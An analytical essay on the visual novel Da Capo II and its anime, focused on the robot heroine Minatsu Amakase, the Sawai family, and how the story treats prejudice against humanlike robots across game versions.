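# Da Capo II and prejudice against humanlike robots

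## The game, its world and its robots

*Da Capo II* is a Japanese visual novel, a game told mainly through text, pictures and voice acting, in which the player's occasional choices decide how the story continues. The studio Circus released it for Windows in May 2006 as the sequel to *Da Capo* (2002). Most of it is a school romance on an island where the cherry trees never stop flowering. One of its six heroines, Minatsu Amakase, is a robot who looks human and shows emotions. She hates humans when she first wakes, and she attends school among people who regard robots as tools. Her story runs through the original game, an anime series and several later games, but it is not the same in all of them, so a claim about her may be true of only some versions.

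### Choices, parts and routes

Playing *Da Capo II* mostly means reading. The text is either conversation or the inner thoughts of the protagonist, a student named Yoshiyuki Sakurai. Every so often, the player picks one of two or three options for what Yoshiyuki does or where he goes. The player can also set his alarm clock, which determines the events of the following morning. The choices lead into a route, a branch of the story with its own ending. In this kind of game, a heroine is a female character with her own route. *Da Capo II* has six heroines, and seeing all their routes means starting again several times. The reviewer for the games site Operation Rainfall (2017) estimates that the whole game takes more than 30 hours.

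The story has three parts, which cover the school's preparations for a Christmas party in mid-December, the winter holiday, and the return to school in January. According to Operation Rainfall, the player first decides whether Yoshiyuki's class will put on a puppet show or a haunted house. The puppet show makes the heroines Anzu Yukimura, Koko Tsukishima and Otome Asakura available at lunchtime and after school, while the haunted house makes Minatsu, Nanaka Shirakawa and Yume Asakura available instead. A map shows where each girl is. The party and the holiday depend on which heroine Yoshiyuki spends the most time with. The holiday has three versions, one for Anzu and Minatsu, one for Nanaka and Koko, and one for the Asakura sisters. The story doesn't narrow to a single heroine until January.

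These pairs match how Circus divided the writing. Kōta Takeuchi was the main writer of Minatsu's and Anzu's stories, and Mochizuki JET (a pen name) of Nanaka's and Koko's. The project's director, Chihare Ameno, wrote most of Otome's and Yume's. Takeuchi therefore probably wrote much of the 2006 game's material about robots.

The sisters' routes stay locked until a player finishes either Anzu's or Minatsu's route and also either Koko's or Nanaka's, according to Operation Rainfall. Fans on TV Tropes' *Da Capo II* page give a stricter rule, that the player must complete three of those four. Operation Rainfall's version fits the pairing of the heroines better, but under either rule a player can skip Minatsu's route and still reach the sisters. Players must finish every route, including hers, to unlock the last one, which is told from the point of view of the school's principal, Sakura Yoshino,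 and explains events that otherwise remain obscure. Fuwanovel's *D.C. II ~Da Capo II~ Review* likewise describes a "True Route" that opens only to those who have read all the others. So two people can play *Da Capo II* at length and come away with very different ideas of how much it has to do with robots.

### Hatsunejima and its people

The setting is Hatsunejima, a fictional crescent-shaped island. In the first game, a magical cherry tree keeps the blossoms out all year and gives some islanders odd powers. That game's protagonist, Jun'ichi Asakura, sees other people's dreams, and a schoolmate hears their thoughts. *Da Capo II* takes place 53 years later. Jun'ichi's cousin Sakura Yoshino, a magician, was tired of being alone and made a wish on a new artificial tree, still a prototype, which gave her a son, Yoshiyuki.

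According to TV Tropes contributors, the old tree granted only pure and gentle wishes, but Sakura's new tree grants all wishes, including malicious ones, so the island suffers more and more accidents. Otome eventually has to choose between letting the accidents continue and withering the tree, which would erase Yoshiyuki, who exists because of a wish. Robots play no part in this main plot, but it reveals that the boy who befriends Minatsu, a robot made in a laboratory, is himself an artificial being created by magic.

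Nearly everyone important to Minatsu's story studies or works at Kazami Academy, the island's school. Yoshiyuki is in the third year of its junior high section. He spent part of his childhood in the Asakura household and treats the two Asakura girls, Jun'ichi's granddaughters, as his sisters. Otome, the elder, is president of the student council. Yume, the younger, is a second-year student in Minatsu's class. Koko is Yoshiyuki's classmate and childhood friend. Sakura, who runs the school, is in her sixties but still looks like a child.

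Maika Mizukoshi teaches physical education at the school and is also a leading professor at the Amakase research institute and Minatsu's guardian. Maya Sawai, the class representative in Yoshiyuki's class, hates robots because of her father's career building them and his death.

Minatsu herself comes into the story from below. Yoshiyuki finds her in a space beneath the school and wakes her by accident, and she then joins Yume's class as a transfer student. This is concealment: a robot lives among people as a human and keeps her nature secret. (Operation Rainfall's reviewer keeps the secret too, and introduces her only as a "mysterious transfer student".)

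### Makers, versions and sales

Circus Northern, the group within the studio that had made the first *Da Capo*, also made this game. Tororo, the president of Circus, headed the production and worked on the music. Natsuki Tanihara drew the original designs for Minatsu, Yume and Sakura. Circus advertised the game as a "ticklish school romance adventure", though one of its characters is a robot who hates people.

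Many versions followed. The ones below relate to Minatsu or the Sawai family. A fan disc is a smaller follow-up game with extra stories about an earlier game's characters.

| Date | Version | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2006 | *Da Capo II*, Windows | The original game, for adults, with six heroines |
| 27 April 2007 | *Spring Celebration*, Windows | Fan disc with stories set after the six endings |
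| October to December 2007 | Anime, first season | 13 episodes by the studio Feel |
| April to June 2008 | Anime, second season | 13 episodes by the same studio |
| 29 May 2008 | *Plus Situation*, PlayStation 2 | All-ages version with six more heroines, Maya Sawai among them |
| 26 December 2008 | *Plus Communication*, Windows | The expanded game again, for adults |
| 18 December 2009 | *Fall in Love*, Windows | Fan disc about the added heroines |
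| 24 December 2010 | *Da Capo II* in English, Windows | Translation of the original game |

MangaGamer (2010) published the English edition and said in its announcement that newcomers could play it without knowing the first game. It also pointed out that *Da Capo II* appears in a character's game collection in the first episode of *Oreimo*, a popular anime of that year. The translation covers only the 2006 game. Most English-speaking fans know Maya's route and the later fan discs through summaries and databases, so their claims about the Sawai family deserve more caution than their claims about Minatsu's route.

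The game sold well in Japan. It was the best-selling title of 2006 at the online shop Getchu.com, and *Spring Celebration* ranked sixth there the following year, but these rankings cover a single retailer and do not include the number of copies sold. In October 2007, the Japanese games monthly *Dengeki G's Magazine* published a readers' poll of the best games of this type. *Da Capo II* came seventh out of 249 with 47 votes, so the poll is evidence of little beyond a loyal following among the magazine's readers.

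### Miharu, the earlier robot

Players who knew the first *Da Capo* had already met a robot at Kazami Academy. In that game, Miharu Amakase is a human girl, a cheerful junior high student who loves bananas and has been friends with Jun'ichi and his adopted sister Nemu since childhood. After an accident leaves her in a coma, a robot built in her likeness takes her place at school. The robot has some memories copied from the real Miharu but no other experience of the world. Koyomi Shirakawa, who is Jun'ichi's teacher and a researcher at the Amakase laboratory, is in charge of the robot and asks Jun'ichi to look after it.

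Jun'ichi's main task is to keep people from finding out. The robot has the real girl's enthusiasm, and when it starts to overheat her circuits, he has to hurry her out of sight. She gets her power from bananas, sunlight and a spring motor, which someone must occasionally wind with a key in her back. At the end of her story she stops functioning, with Jun'ichi beside her, and some time later the human Miharu wakes up and returns to her friends. The story is sad because the robot's life is short and her identity is borrowed, and public hatred of robots does not seem to play a part.

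Circus gave Minatsu many of Miharu's traits. She has the same surname, Amakase, and the same spring motor and key. She also runs on bananas, although, according to the series' wiki on Fandom, she claims to hate them. Her musical theme is a remix of Miharu's. Her story has similar supporting characters, including a teacher who is also a robot researcher and a boy who helps the newcomer get by.

Her name also continues the pattern. Minatsu combines the characters for "beautiful" and "summer", while Miharu contains the word for spring. Two later kinds of robot, Miaki and Mifuyu, supply autumn and winter. TV Tropes contributors note that the English release doesn't explain the link to Miharu, so newcomers may wonder why spring is missing. Fandom's contributors break the surname down into "heaven" or "sky" and "shackles". This suits a robot in Minatsu's position, but Miharu's family already had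 the name in 2002, so Circus almost certainly didn't choose it with Minatsu in mind.

Despite these resemblances, the two robots have very different roles. Miharu stands in for a particular person, whose friends want that person back. Minatsu has no human original, so if she is to belong at Kazami Academy, it must be as herself.

*D.C. ~Da Capo~ Re:tune*, a remake of the first *Da Capo*, came out worldwide on 30 October 2025, according to Gematsu's page on the game. The cast list on Nintendo's store page includes Miharu, the earlier robot. Tanihara, who designed Minatsu, is one of the remake's artists.

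### Robots 53 years later

In the second game's society, robots are treated as tools and sold as products. Maya's father designed a model of maid robot, and customers plagued him with complaints, according to TV Tropes contributors. In a harsher description of *D.C.II*, the video game database MobyGames attributes Minatsu's initial distrust of Yoshiyuki to "mankind's mistreatment of her race". On this reading, she hates humans because of how they treated robots, not because of a quirk in her programming.

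People seem to object less to the machines than to their likeness to human beings. Minatsu is very humanlike, and TV Tropes contributors recount her grumbling that she has no need for a function such as sore muscles. The Miaki and Mifuyu lines are visibly less human, with movements that are slightly off and mannerisms no person would have. The same contributors say that details in Minatsu's route in the game more or less confirm that the makers did this on purpose, because people do not like robots that are too human. If that is right, the engineers of this world could build a robot who passes for a schoolgirl but chose to stop doing so.

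This account does not fit easily with the *Sawai Miaki* entry on VNDB, a user-maintained database of visual novels. There, Miaki is a single robot, the prototype of the Mifuyu model. She lived with the Sawais, looked after Maya and quickly became one of the family, which does not sound like a machine with inhuman manners. Perhaps the prototype was much closer to a person than the models that went on sale, but that is a guess. The entry also belongs to *Fall in Love*, the 2009 fan disc, and nobody may have had its details in mind when Takeuchi wrote Minatsu's route three years earlier.

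The two accounts agree on the general state of opinion. The VNDB entry says Miaki was destroyed because the world "wasn't yet ready to accept robots", and blames groups of people full of fear and prejudice. Their violence goes well beyond unease at an odd resemblance, and it gives Minatsu a practical reason to hide that she is a robot. Miharu never had that reason, because the secret Jun'ichi was protecting was about one girl's illness.

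## Minatsu's route and the Sawai family in the games

In the 2006 game, Minatsu's route covers about six weeks, from her waking in mid-December through January, followed by an epilogue set more than two years later. The anime spreads the same relationship over an autumn and ends it differently. Fans who know both versions tend to mix them up in their notes.

### Waking and hiding

In the game, Yoshiyuki wakes Minatsu beneath the school in the weeks before the Christmas party. The fullest description of the scene comes from the anime, as retold by the blog Random Curiosity. In that version, a girl is asleep in a capsule at the end of an underground passage, Yoshiyuki presses a red button by mistake, and alarms sound. Minatsu, who had wanted to sleep for a long time, punches him and tells him that she hates two things, bananas and humans. The teacher Maika Mizukoshi takes her away and wants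 Yoshiyuki and his classmate Suginami to forget what they have seen. The anime's writers may have taken all of this from the game, but only the location and the waking are certain to be in both.

According to MobyGames, Minatsu hates humans in the game because they mistreat robots. Yoshiyuki has mistreated nobody, but she judges him for being human before she knows anything else about him, much as people in her world judge robots. It is less clear how far she means to go. TV Tropes contributors say she initially wants to kill all humans, while in the anime she plans to take over the world and begs Yoshiyuki not to tell anyone. In both accounts, she drops the idea as she gets to know him and his friends.

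She then joins Yume's class as a transfer student and starts hiding that she is a robot. TV Tropes contributors describe her as a frequent and terrible liar whose denials are so specific that they give her away. Yoshiyuki is little better, at least with Otome and Yume, who can tell when he lies. Minatsu also shows no sign of wanting to be human. One of her complaints is that she has no rocket punch despite being a robot. Concealment protects her from other people's dislike of robots, but it also makes her hide something she seems rather proud of.

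Yoshiyuki helps her get used to living among humans. Her pride makes kindness hard to accept, so he learns to word his invitations to let her say yes quickly. The same contributors say that she stays affectionate once her dislike of him wears off. Her opinion of humanity seems to change through meeting several people it does not fit rather than through argument. The contributors also recall a passing remark, outside her own route, that she has found a boyfriend. If they are right, she can make a life among humans even when the player has Yoshiyuki choose someone else.

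### Exposure

Minatsu's exposure as a robot is the hardest part of her route to establish. Fandom's *Minatsu Amakase* page places the discovery of her secret, the other students' wariness and her expulsion in the anime's first season, and mentions the visual novel only in describing her decision to go back to sleep. The accident that reveals her secret, the expulsion and the farewell ceremony can therefore be safely attributed only to the anime.

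Even so, the game must contain some hostility, because Minatsu would have no reason to wait for a friendlier world if this one had welcomed her. The MobyGames credits for the Windows game include Maya Sawai, her younger brother Yuuto, a Dr Amakase and Mu, a maid robot that Maya's father created. The Sawai family's connection with robots therefore almost certainly comes from the original story rather than the anime. In the anime, Minatsu saves Yuuto from a car and wins over Maya. The game may also contain a rescue, but the credits alone can't confirm that.

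TV Tropes contributors also recall, without saying which version they mean, that Minatsu once reflects on her own attitude when she first woke and decides that she probably has no right to be very angry about how people treat her. This is generous, but it concedes too much. She and the people who dislike her make the same mistake about each other, but they have more power over her than she has over them. The worst Yoshiyuki suffers from her hatred is a punch. Humans build robots, sell them and decide whether one may sit in a classroom, so people who dislike her can take away nearly everything she has.

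### The ending

In the game's ending, Minatsu decides to go back to sleep until humans and robots get on better. She wakes two years and a few months later and, according to Fandom, can finally attend school as part of a trial of robot integration. TV Tropes describes a government effort to improve relations, with Minatsu among the first robots assigned to it. She presumably no longer hides that she is a robot, since the trial would make little sense if the other students thought she was human.

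The wait is short enough that Minatsu's friends could still be at the academy when she wakes. Yoshiyuki is in his last year of junior high when the story begins. If Minatsu goes to sleep around the end of January, he would be in his last year of senior high when she wakes, and Yume would be a year behind him. This is only a calculation from the Japanese school calendar, and it assumes that both stay at the academy.

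Minatsu's ending also differs in its music. The other five heroines' routes share three closing songs, each by a single singer. Minatsu's route closes with "Aogeba tōtoshi", a song of thanks to teachers that Japanese students have traditionally sung at graduation. Twenty cast members sing it together, which must be close to the whole cast, since MobyGames credits 22 named characters and one actress, Arisu Kagami, plays three of them (Minatsu, Mu and Sakura's pet Harimao). With this song, Circus gives Minatsu the send-off of an ordinary student. The song may also mean that the game has its own graduation scene, more than a year before the anime staged one, but it doesn't prove this.

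### Professor Sawai and Miaki

According to TV Tropes contributors, complaints from customers who had bought his robots drove Maya's father, Professor Takuma Sawai, to suicide, and Maya came to hate all robots as a result. In this account, no robot harmed him.

In the anime, according to Random Curiosity, Maya tells Yoshiyuki she knows that Minatsu did not push her father towards his death and that not all robots are bad, but says that robots still ruined her family. Explaining Minatsu's innocence to her would therefore be no use, because she already knows about it and it doesn't change how she feels.

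*Plus Situation* and its Windows counterpart, *Plus Communication*, give Maya her own route, which reveals an older and worse loss. She had found her elder sister's broken body with the mechanical parts showing, and learned that her sister was a robot her father had built. An anti-robot extremist had destroyed her sister and received only a light sentence, which outraged robot designers.

The sister Maya lost is evidently Miaki. VNDB lists her only in the later fan disc, *Fall in Love*, so the expanded game may tell her story without showing her on screen. Miaki was a robot who looked after Maya because the professor and his wife were always busy, and the couple gave her the family's surname. Arisu Kagami voices both Miaki and Minatsu in the Windows games.

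In the 2006 game, according to TV Tropes contributors, Miaki and Mifuyu are product lines of robots with slightly inhuman movements and manners. Two or three years later, Circus apparently reused the name Miaki for a character whom a child could take for her sister. That would explain why the descriptions of Miaki are so inconsistent.

The accounts also differ over who was to blame. VNDB's contributors describe aggressive groups rather than a single extremist, and say these groups also drove Professor Sawai to suicide. In the version with dissatisfied customers, Maya blames robots for how the customers behaved. In the version with hostile groups, she has come to share the hatred of the people who destroyed her sister and drove her father to suicide.

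This is strange but plausible. *Programmed Pain*, Sexton's dissertation on robot fiction, argues that violence against robots can be a way of "unmaking identity". That describes Miaki's end well. The attacker wrecks her body, and when Maya sees the machinery, she loses what she thought she knew about her sister. Maya may have felt deceived by her family rather than concluding that a robot can be a sister, since her parents had hidden what Miaki was even from their own child. This motive is a guess, but in the expanded story, the student who most dislikes robots had once loved one.

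Maya's route is still a romance. MobyGames' entry for the expanded game, *D.C.II P.C*, describes it as being about which girl Yoshiyuki most wants to be with. In such a story, Miaki's destruction matters mainly as a private loss that explains a classmate's coldness. The light sentence raises the public question of whether the law should protect robots, but there is no sign that anyone in the route tries to change the law.

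### Who decides for a robot

Yoshiyuki wakes Minatsu by accident, without her consent. This is easy to forgive, but she could not have prevented it. She sleeps in a place that other people control and needs someone to wind her spring, so whether she is awake depends partly on other people. At the end of her route she chooses when to sleep, but it is unclear who decides that the world has improved enough to wake her.

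It is also unclear who owns Minatsu. Other robots in this society are sold as goods, but she has a guardian, as a child would. Her guardian, Maika, works for both the Amakase laboratory and the school. If the laboratory wanted Minatsu back, or the school wanted her gone, Maika would have to oppose one of her own employers on Minatsu's behalf. Maika's kindness may be enough to prevent a conflict, but a robot with a less sympathetic guardian would have little protection.

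Minatsu attends Kazami Academy twice, first in secret and then with official permission as part of a trial. Neither arrangement gives her a right to be there, and no human student at the academy attends on such terms. While she is in hiding, she can stay only as long as the secret is kept. The trial improves her position by letting her attend openly, but officials can end it if they dislike the results. It is also unclear whether the trial is meant to test the robots' fitness for school or the other students' readiness for them. In the second case, Minatsu could behave perfectly and still lose her place.

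The most natural argument for giving Minatsu a better standing is that she has feelings. She laughs, sulks and takes offence, and her friends treat her accordingly. Miaki's case shows how little legal protection this gives a robot. Her family gave her their name and trusted her with their daughter, yet the man who destroyed her got off lightly, as one would expect if the court regarded her as property. VNDB, by contrast, treats her as a person and lists her as the subject of a homicide. Affection protects a robot only among people who know her, and Miaki's attacker was presumably a stranger.

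Relying on feelings raises a further difficulty because other people have to recognise them. Manufacturers in this world have already made their later robots less humanlike to suit public taste. If an expressive face earns a robot better treatment, a company can take that treatment away by changing the face, whatever the robot feels. Minatsu would easily pass a test based on expressiveness, but a maid robot like Mu might not, and her result would depend more on her design than on her inner life. Feelings may well be the right basis for a robot's standing, but people would then have to look for them in robots less charming than Minatsu.

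### A free choice or a concession

There is a good case for reading Minatsu's ending as hopeful. She chooses to sleep rather than being switched off by someone else. In the anime, at least, she originally wanted to sleep to get away from humans, but in the game's ending she does it so that she can live with them on better terms. The plan works fairly soon, and she wakes up with a future ahead of her, unlike Miharu's robot double in the first game, who ran down.

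Still, Minatsu's choice was limited. As far as one can tell, she could have gone on hiding, lived openly among people who resented her, or slept. The people who resent her give up nothing while she sleeps. They finish school and change their minds at their own pace, while she misses more than two years of her friends' lives. She also loses the kind of contact with people that changed her own mind about humans.

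Minatsu's sleep doesn't improve anyone's opinion of robots either. The seasons in the robots' names suggest that Minatsu came before Miaki. Miaki helped bring up Maya, who is now about fifteen, so Minatsu was probably asleep under the school when Miaki was attacked. People were no kinder to robots when Minatsu woke from that first long sleep. If they are kinder after her second, that is because other people used the time well, perhaps in government, at the institute or among her friends. The hopeful reading depends on what those people did, and little is known about that.

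A defender of the ending could argue that sleep was the safe course, and what happened to Miaki makes that hard to dispute. But players in 2006 probably knew nothing of the sister or the light sentence, which seem to have entered the story with *Plus Situation*. And if Minatsu withdraws because people might destroy her, she is acting sensibly under a threat rather than freely. The later games make her decision look both wiser and more like a concession. On balance, concession is the better reading of the route, even though the epilogue rewards her patience.

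### Minatsu in *Da Capo III*

Circus released *Da Capo III*, which is set 20 years after *Da Capo II*, in April 2012. Kōta Takeuchi, the main writer of Minatsu's original route, wrote the new game with the director, Chihare Ameno. Minatsu is now in charge of the Amakase Detective Agency. According to Fandom, she leads it with Yuzu Kohinata, who was a frightened little girl in hospital, facing a dangerous operation, in Nanaka's route of the earlier game. In other descriptions, Yuzu is an employee, as is her friend Yuuhi Takanashi. In both versions, humans work with or for a robot who used to need a guardian.

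The agency's main role in the plot concerns magic. The new protagonist, Kiyotaka Yoshino, brings it evidence about the island's cherry tree, and Minatsu and her colleagues help him make sense of it. In the 2013 anime of *Da Capo III*, Minatsu recognises Sakura Yoshino, who has lost her memory. When Kiyotaka visits the agency in a later episode, he first hears an explanation of robots and learns about Minatsu's past. The episode may explain robots because they are still unfamiliar to a student at Kazami Academy, or because the writers were thinking of viewers who had not seen *Da Capo II*.

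In her new position, Minatsu seems to live openly as a robot and do skilled work that people come to her for. This does not prove that the integration trial succeeded, because *Da Capo III* does not have to follow the ending of her route, and a Minatsu who never went back to sleep could have reached the same position. It is unknown whether she is still legally the institute's property.

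## Minatsu's exposure and expulsion in the anime

In the anime's first season, all of Kazami Academy learns that Minatsu is a robot. Her schoolmates gossip about her and someone bullies her, but most of them eventually take her side. The school's board expels her anyway. This is probably the fullest account in any version of how people at the school react to her.

Chihare Ameno, the game's director, also planned the first season's overall story, but Kōta Takeuchi, the main writer of Minatsu's route, is not among the credited scriptwriters. One episode guide lists Kei Oikawa as the first season's director, probably by mistake, since *Hideki OKAMOTO*, a page in Anime News Network's user-edited encyclopedia, and other staff lists credit Okamoto as director of both seasons.

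### Two heroines in one autumn

In the game, the player's choice between the puppet show and the haunted house separates Koko's story from Minatsu's. The anime has no player to make that choice, so its writers put both stories in the same autumn. Koko tells Yoshiyuki she loves him in the first episode and they become a couple, and he wakes Minatsu in the second episode.

While the season was still running, a commenter on Random Curiosity who knew the game explained that the writers had merged the heroines' routes into one timeline and were working through them in turn, with Koko and Minatsu as the first pair. The commenter had also noticed that the music company Lantis, one of the show's producers, was advertising character songs for these two as heroines of the "first half". Some fans learned from this that a second season was coming.

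The merger makes Minatsu's story one of friendship, since Yoshiyuki is already Koko's boyfriend, and helping Minatsu takes time away from Koko. In Random Curiosity's summary of the second episode, Koko makes lunch, but he misses it because he is exploring the passage where Minatsu sleeps. The next day he forgets another lunch while reading Minatsu's operating manual. He makes up for it with an afternoon in the park, but Minatsu begins to overheat and he has to carry her off to find bananas, which she needs every eight hours.

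He also has to lie to his sisters, telling them that Minatsu has come back from abroad and that he is looking after her because his English is good. Yume then asks him to request the soy sauce in English, and he can't. When Koko asks why he has the job, he decides to tell her the truth, but according to Random Curiosity she stops him because she trusts him. Minatsu's secret stays safe, but Koko still has no explanation for his disappearances.

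In episode 7, the singer Nanaka warns Yoshiyuki that his kindness to everyone will hurt someone, and tells him to cherish Koko. Nanaka is talking about herself, but the warning applies just as well to Minatsu.

### Before the school knows

On the afternoon after Minatsu wakes, Yoshiyuki's class has a lesson on the development of robots. He has just seen a robot lose her temper, so he asks Maya, the class representative, whether any robots have human feelings. She doesn't think so.

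Maya is right about nearly every robot she could have met. The viewer mahius (2015), who reviewed the first season on Anime-Planet, writes that some people in the show's society rioted because they feared robots would replace them. After the outcry, robots became uncommon, and manufacturers settled on one standard model with limited functions and no will, thoughts or feelings. Minatsu is an exception. Public hostility helped to make Maya's answer largely accurate. After people objected to robots, companies stopped giving them feelings, which then made it easier to regard them as tools.

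The riots also involve a fear of losing jobs, but nobody at Kazami Academy seems to worry that Minatsu will take theirs. The hostility she meets has other causes, so reassurance about employment would do little to help her.

In the sixth episode, "I Hate Humans", Otome asks Yoshiyuki to befriend Minatsu, but his first attempt fails. The next day he bumps into her, making her drop her plans for taking over the world. Embarrassed, she tells him why she hates humans. Summaries of the episode don't make her exact reasons clear, but she later speaks of having held a grudge, which fits the game's explanation that humans mistreat robots.

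The scene is comic, but a frightened islander could take those plans as proof that robots are dangerous. Yoshiyuki keeps spending time with Minatsu and judges her by her behavior, which is easier because she is obviously bad at conspiring.

In episode 8, Yoshiyuki and his friends are shopping for a class trip when an accident endangers Yume. Minatsu saves her, which reveals that Minatsu is a robot. Her friends stay friends with her, although Maya and Koko both seem troubled. Koko's unease may have nothing to do with robots, since she has just learned that Yoshiyuki, her boyfriend, has kept Minatsu's secret from her since episode 2.

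### Gossip and the stolen shoes

Yoshiyuki's class then leaves for Nara, where Maya behaves oddly whenever robots come up. While the class is away, rumours that Minatsu is a robot spread through the school. It isn't clear who starts them.

The rumours that Minatsu is a robot are true, so her defenders can either lie or argue that it doesn't matter. Until now, everyone has lied. Otome and Yume stand up for her, and Otome collapses from the strain. Yume telephones Yoshiyuki, who goes straight home. This breaks his promise to visit a shrine with Koko on the last day of the trip and damages their relationship.

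The talk continues in episode 11, and Sakura, the principal, suggests that Minatsu stay at her house for a while. The suggestion is kind, but it requires Minatsu to change how she lives while the people talking about her can carry on as before.

In episode 12, someone steals Minatsu's shoes, and Yoshiyuki finds them in the school incinerator. He is furious and asks her why she isn't. She tells him that she is used to it and that it is enough for her if he is angry in her place.

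People can spread gossip without meaning harm, but whoever put Minatsu's shoes in an incinerator decided to hurt her. That person did not necessarily have a strong opinion about robots, since students at this school bully humans too. In the seventh episode, as Random Curiosity describes it, a group of girls corners Nanaka for turning down a popular boy. Someone secretly photographs her with Yoshiyuki and leaves the pictures in Koko's shoe locker with a warning. Some of what Minatsu suffers may be the same ordinary cruelty, with her being a robot as the excuse.

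Nanaka doesn't defend herself either. She thinks people who distrust her would keep distrusting her whatever she told them. Both girls rely on the few people who already believe in them and don't expect to persuade the rest.

### Maya's grievance

Maya acts more openly than the gossips or the thief. When she returns from Nara, she confronts Yoshiyuki about the rumours and takes the matter to the student council. The council president, Otome, has just made herself ill defending Minatsu, so the report leads only to more arguments. Maika, Minatsu's guardian, explains to Yoshiyuki that Maya's hatred goes back to her father's death.

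On the day of the stolen shoes, Yoshiyuki notices Maya listening to his conversation with Minatsu. When she walks away, he goes after her and demands to know what is wrong with being friends with a robot. He already dislikes her and is angry about the shoes, but Random Curiosity's account does not connect her with the theft.

She doesn't blame Minatsu for her father's death or think that all robots are bad, but she can't accept them after what happened to her family. She adds that her little brother Yuuto can't remember their father's face.

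This objection doesn't depend on Maya's claim in episode 2 that robots have no feelings. Even if Minatsu is innocent, kind and easily hurt, Maya's family is still without a father. Maya says she cannot live with robots as though nothing had happened.

It is hard to criticise Maya for keeping her distance for that reason, since nobody owes Minatsu friendship. But it is a much weaker reason for going to the student council, because the report could lead to Minatsu losing her place at the school, and Maya herself considers her blameless. Maya could reply that the school has a right to know whom it has enrolled, and Minatsu did enter under a false story, but that would not explain why Maya treats her as an enemy.

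Maya is angry partly on behalf of her brother Yuuto, but he doesn't seem to share her anger. When he comes to meet her at the school gates, he runs into the road without looking, in front of a van. Minatsu throws herself over him and takes the impact. Both survive, though she loses power when she tries to stand, and Yoshiyuki and Yume carry her to Maika. Afterwards Yuuto asks about the girl who saved him, because he hasn't thanked her yet, and Maya doesn't know what to tell him. If she wants him to feel as she does about robots, she will have to teach him to feel that way about the one who saved his life.

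### On the roof

By the next day, the news has spread through the school. Minatsu walks into class to applause, and some students apologise for how they treated her. Maya thanks her, and Minatsu invites her to lunch.

The apologies probably matter more than the applause. A person could admire the rescue and still think of Minatsu as a machine that had performed well, since a good safety device would also protect a child. But people do not usually apologise to devices. The students who apologise are treating her as someone they could wrong, which is close to what Maya denied in the second episode.

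Still, the change depends on the unlikely chance that a child needed saving at the school gates. Minatsu was no worse the day before, when her shoes were in the incinerator. She had already risked herself to rescue Yume, and rumours followed. A quieter robot without such a chance might have waited a long time for an apology.

After lunch, Maya asks Minatsu why she helped Yuuto despite everything Maya had done to her. Minatsu explains that she used to be like Maya, except that she hated all humans. Then she met Yoshiyuki and his friends and realised that humans were not bad. She also thought about what her creators had wanted, and she let go of her grudge. Now she hopes to connect the hearts of humans and robots, which to her means getting along with everyone.

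Meeting a few decent humans is enough to change Minatsu's mind about them. Maya has already admitted that robots differ from one another, but her feelings change only because Minatsu saved her brother's life.

Minatsu's thought about her creators may come closer to what troubles Maya. Maya's father built robots too, so by rejecting all robots she also rejects much of what he worked for. It is unclear whether the writers intended this. It is also unclear whether Maya's forgiveness extends to other robots, since she has made peace with Minatsu but might still not want another robot in her class.

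### The board and the farewell

The same day, the school calls Minatsu to the principal's office. Maika tells her that the board of directors has decided to remove her, and that Sakura could not overturn the decision even if she opposed it.

The board acts just when the students have stopped objecting to Minatsu, so it can hardly be protecting the peace of the classroom. Its reasons are not clear. It may not want a robot at the school, and it may also object that Maika and Sakura let her enrol under a false identity. A board with no prejudice might take that deception seriously too, but this board removes the student even though adults arranged it.

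The expulsion also differs from everything that came before it because it doesn't require anyone to hate Minatsu. Someone could address Maya's grief, and the gossips could change their minds. The board's members may never have met Minatsu, and their order would remove her even if they all wished her well.

Yoshiyuki runs off to find Sakura and meets Koko among the cherry trees. Koko guesses correctly that he has left school in the middle of the day for Minatsu's sake. She has always liked his kindness to everyone, but lately it has hurt her, and she suggests that they go back to being friends. His loyalty to Minatsu thus helps to end his relationship with Koko.

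In the last episode, the school announces Minatsu's expulsion, and students refuse to attend classes in protest. Some of them had been whispering about her a few days earlier. Minatsu thanks them in a broadcast that Suginami and Nanaka help her make. Koko plans a graduation ceremony as a farewell, and the band plays, with Yoshiyuki on guitar and Nanaka singing.

Minatsu is a second-year student and not due to graduate, but the students hold a graduation for her because the board doesn't withdraw its order and they cannot restore her place at the school. The ceremony lets her leave with honour, among people who know she is a robot and want her there, which is a great deal for a robot who at first hated humans. She also no longer has to hide what she is.

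The boycott might have achieved more, since a board can ignore a farewell concert more easily than empty classrooms, and the students seem to have had some leverage. But Minatsu wants to get along with everyone, and a long fight in her name would have suited that aim badly. She is easy to love because she wants to be a bridge between humans and robots, but that wish may also make her easy to expel.

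### The second season

The second season begins in winter, after Minatsu has gone. Yoshiyuki's class is split between a puppet show and a haunted house, and he casts the deciding vote for the puppet show. The same choice in the game leads the player away from Minatsu.

A reviewer on Anime-Planet's *Da Capo II Second Season* page attributes Minatsu's absence to her story having ended in the first season. No summary of the 13 episodes includes her in the plot. She could still appear in the background, but the season does not seem to return to the board's decision or to anyone's opinion of robots. It remains unclear where she went after the farewell.

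The new plot follows the malfunctioning cherry tree and the accidents it causes. The tree may also have caused the two accidents that exposed Minatsu (the mysterious one in episode 8 and the one with the van at the school gates). Nothing confirms this, and the same reviewer remembers few accidents in the first season.

Yoshiyuki's story is the closest to Minatsu's, because he is also an artificial person who loses his place at Kazami Academy. According to Random Curiosity, he learns of his magical origin in a dream in episode 10. He thanks Sakura, calls her his mother for the first time, and persuades Otome to let the tree wither even though he will vanish with it. His friends gradually forget him, and by episode 12, according to Random Curiosity, they can't even see him.

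Prejudice plays no part in his case. Sakura and Otome know how he came to exist, and neither loves him any less. Random Curiosity reports that in the finale Otome thinks of him as an ordinary boy. He has advantages Minatsu lacked, since he grew up among these people and nobody on the island has ever rioted against children made by wishes. The tree blooms again, his friends remember him, and he comes home.

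## How players, viewers and scholars have responded

Most people who wrote about *Da Capo II* in English cared more about which girl Yoshiyuki would end up with than about how people treat robots. The fullest record of viewers' reactions is the blog Random Curiosity, where a reviewer called Omni covered the anime as it aired and readers argued in the comments. Scholars have written about robots in other Japanese games and in fiction generally, and some of their ideas are useful for understanding Minatsu's case.

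### Watching the anime as it aired

After the second episode, Random Curiosity's reviewer complained about the pacing. The reviewer doubted that Minatsu would play a critical role, and thought a 13-episode series should not spend most of an episode on her. Omni and some readers recognised a familiar type of character. Omni called her "Miharu-esque", several readers greeted her as Miharu come back, and another joked that she was Chachamaru, a robot from the manga *Negima!*. Nobody remarked on Maya's opinion, in the same episode, that no robot has human feelings.

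Readers who commented on episode 7 at Random Curiosity cared about which girl would end up with Yoshiyuki. Many wanted it to be Nanaka, and some would have settled for anyone but Koko. One defender of the series wondered why people watched romance anime as if the girls were sports teams.

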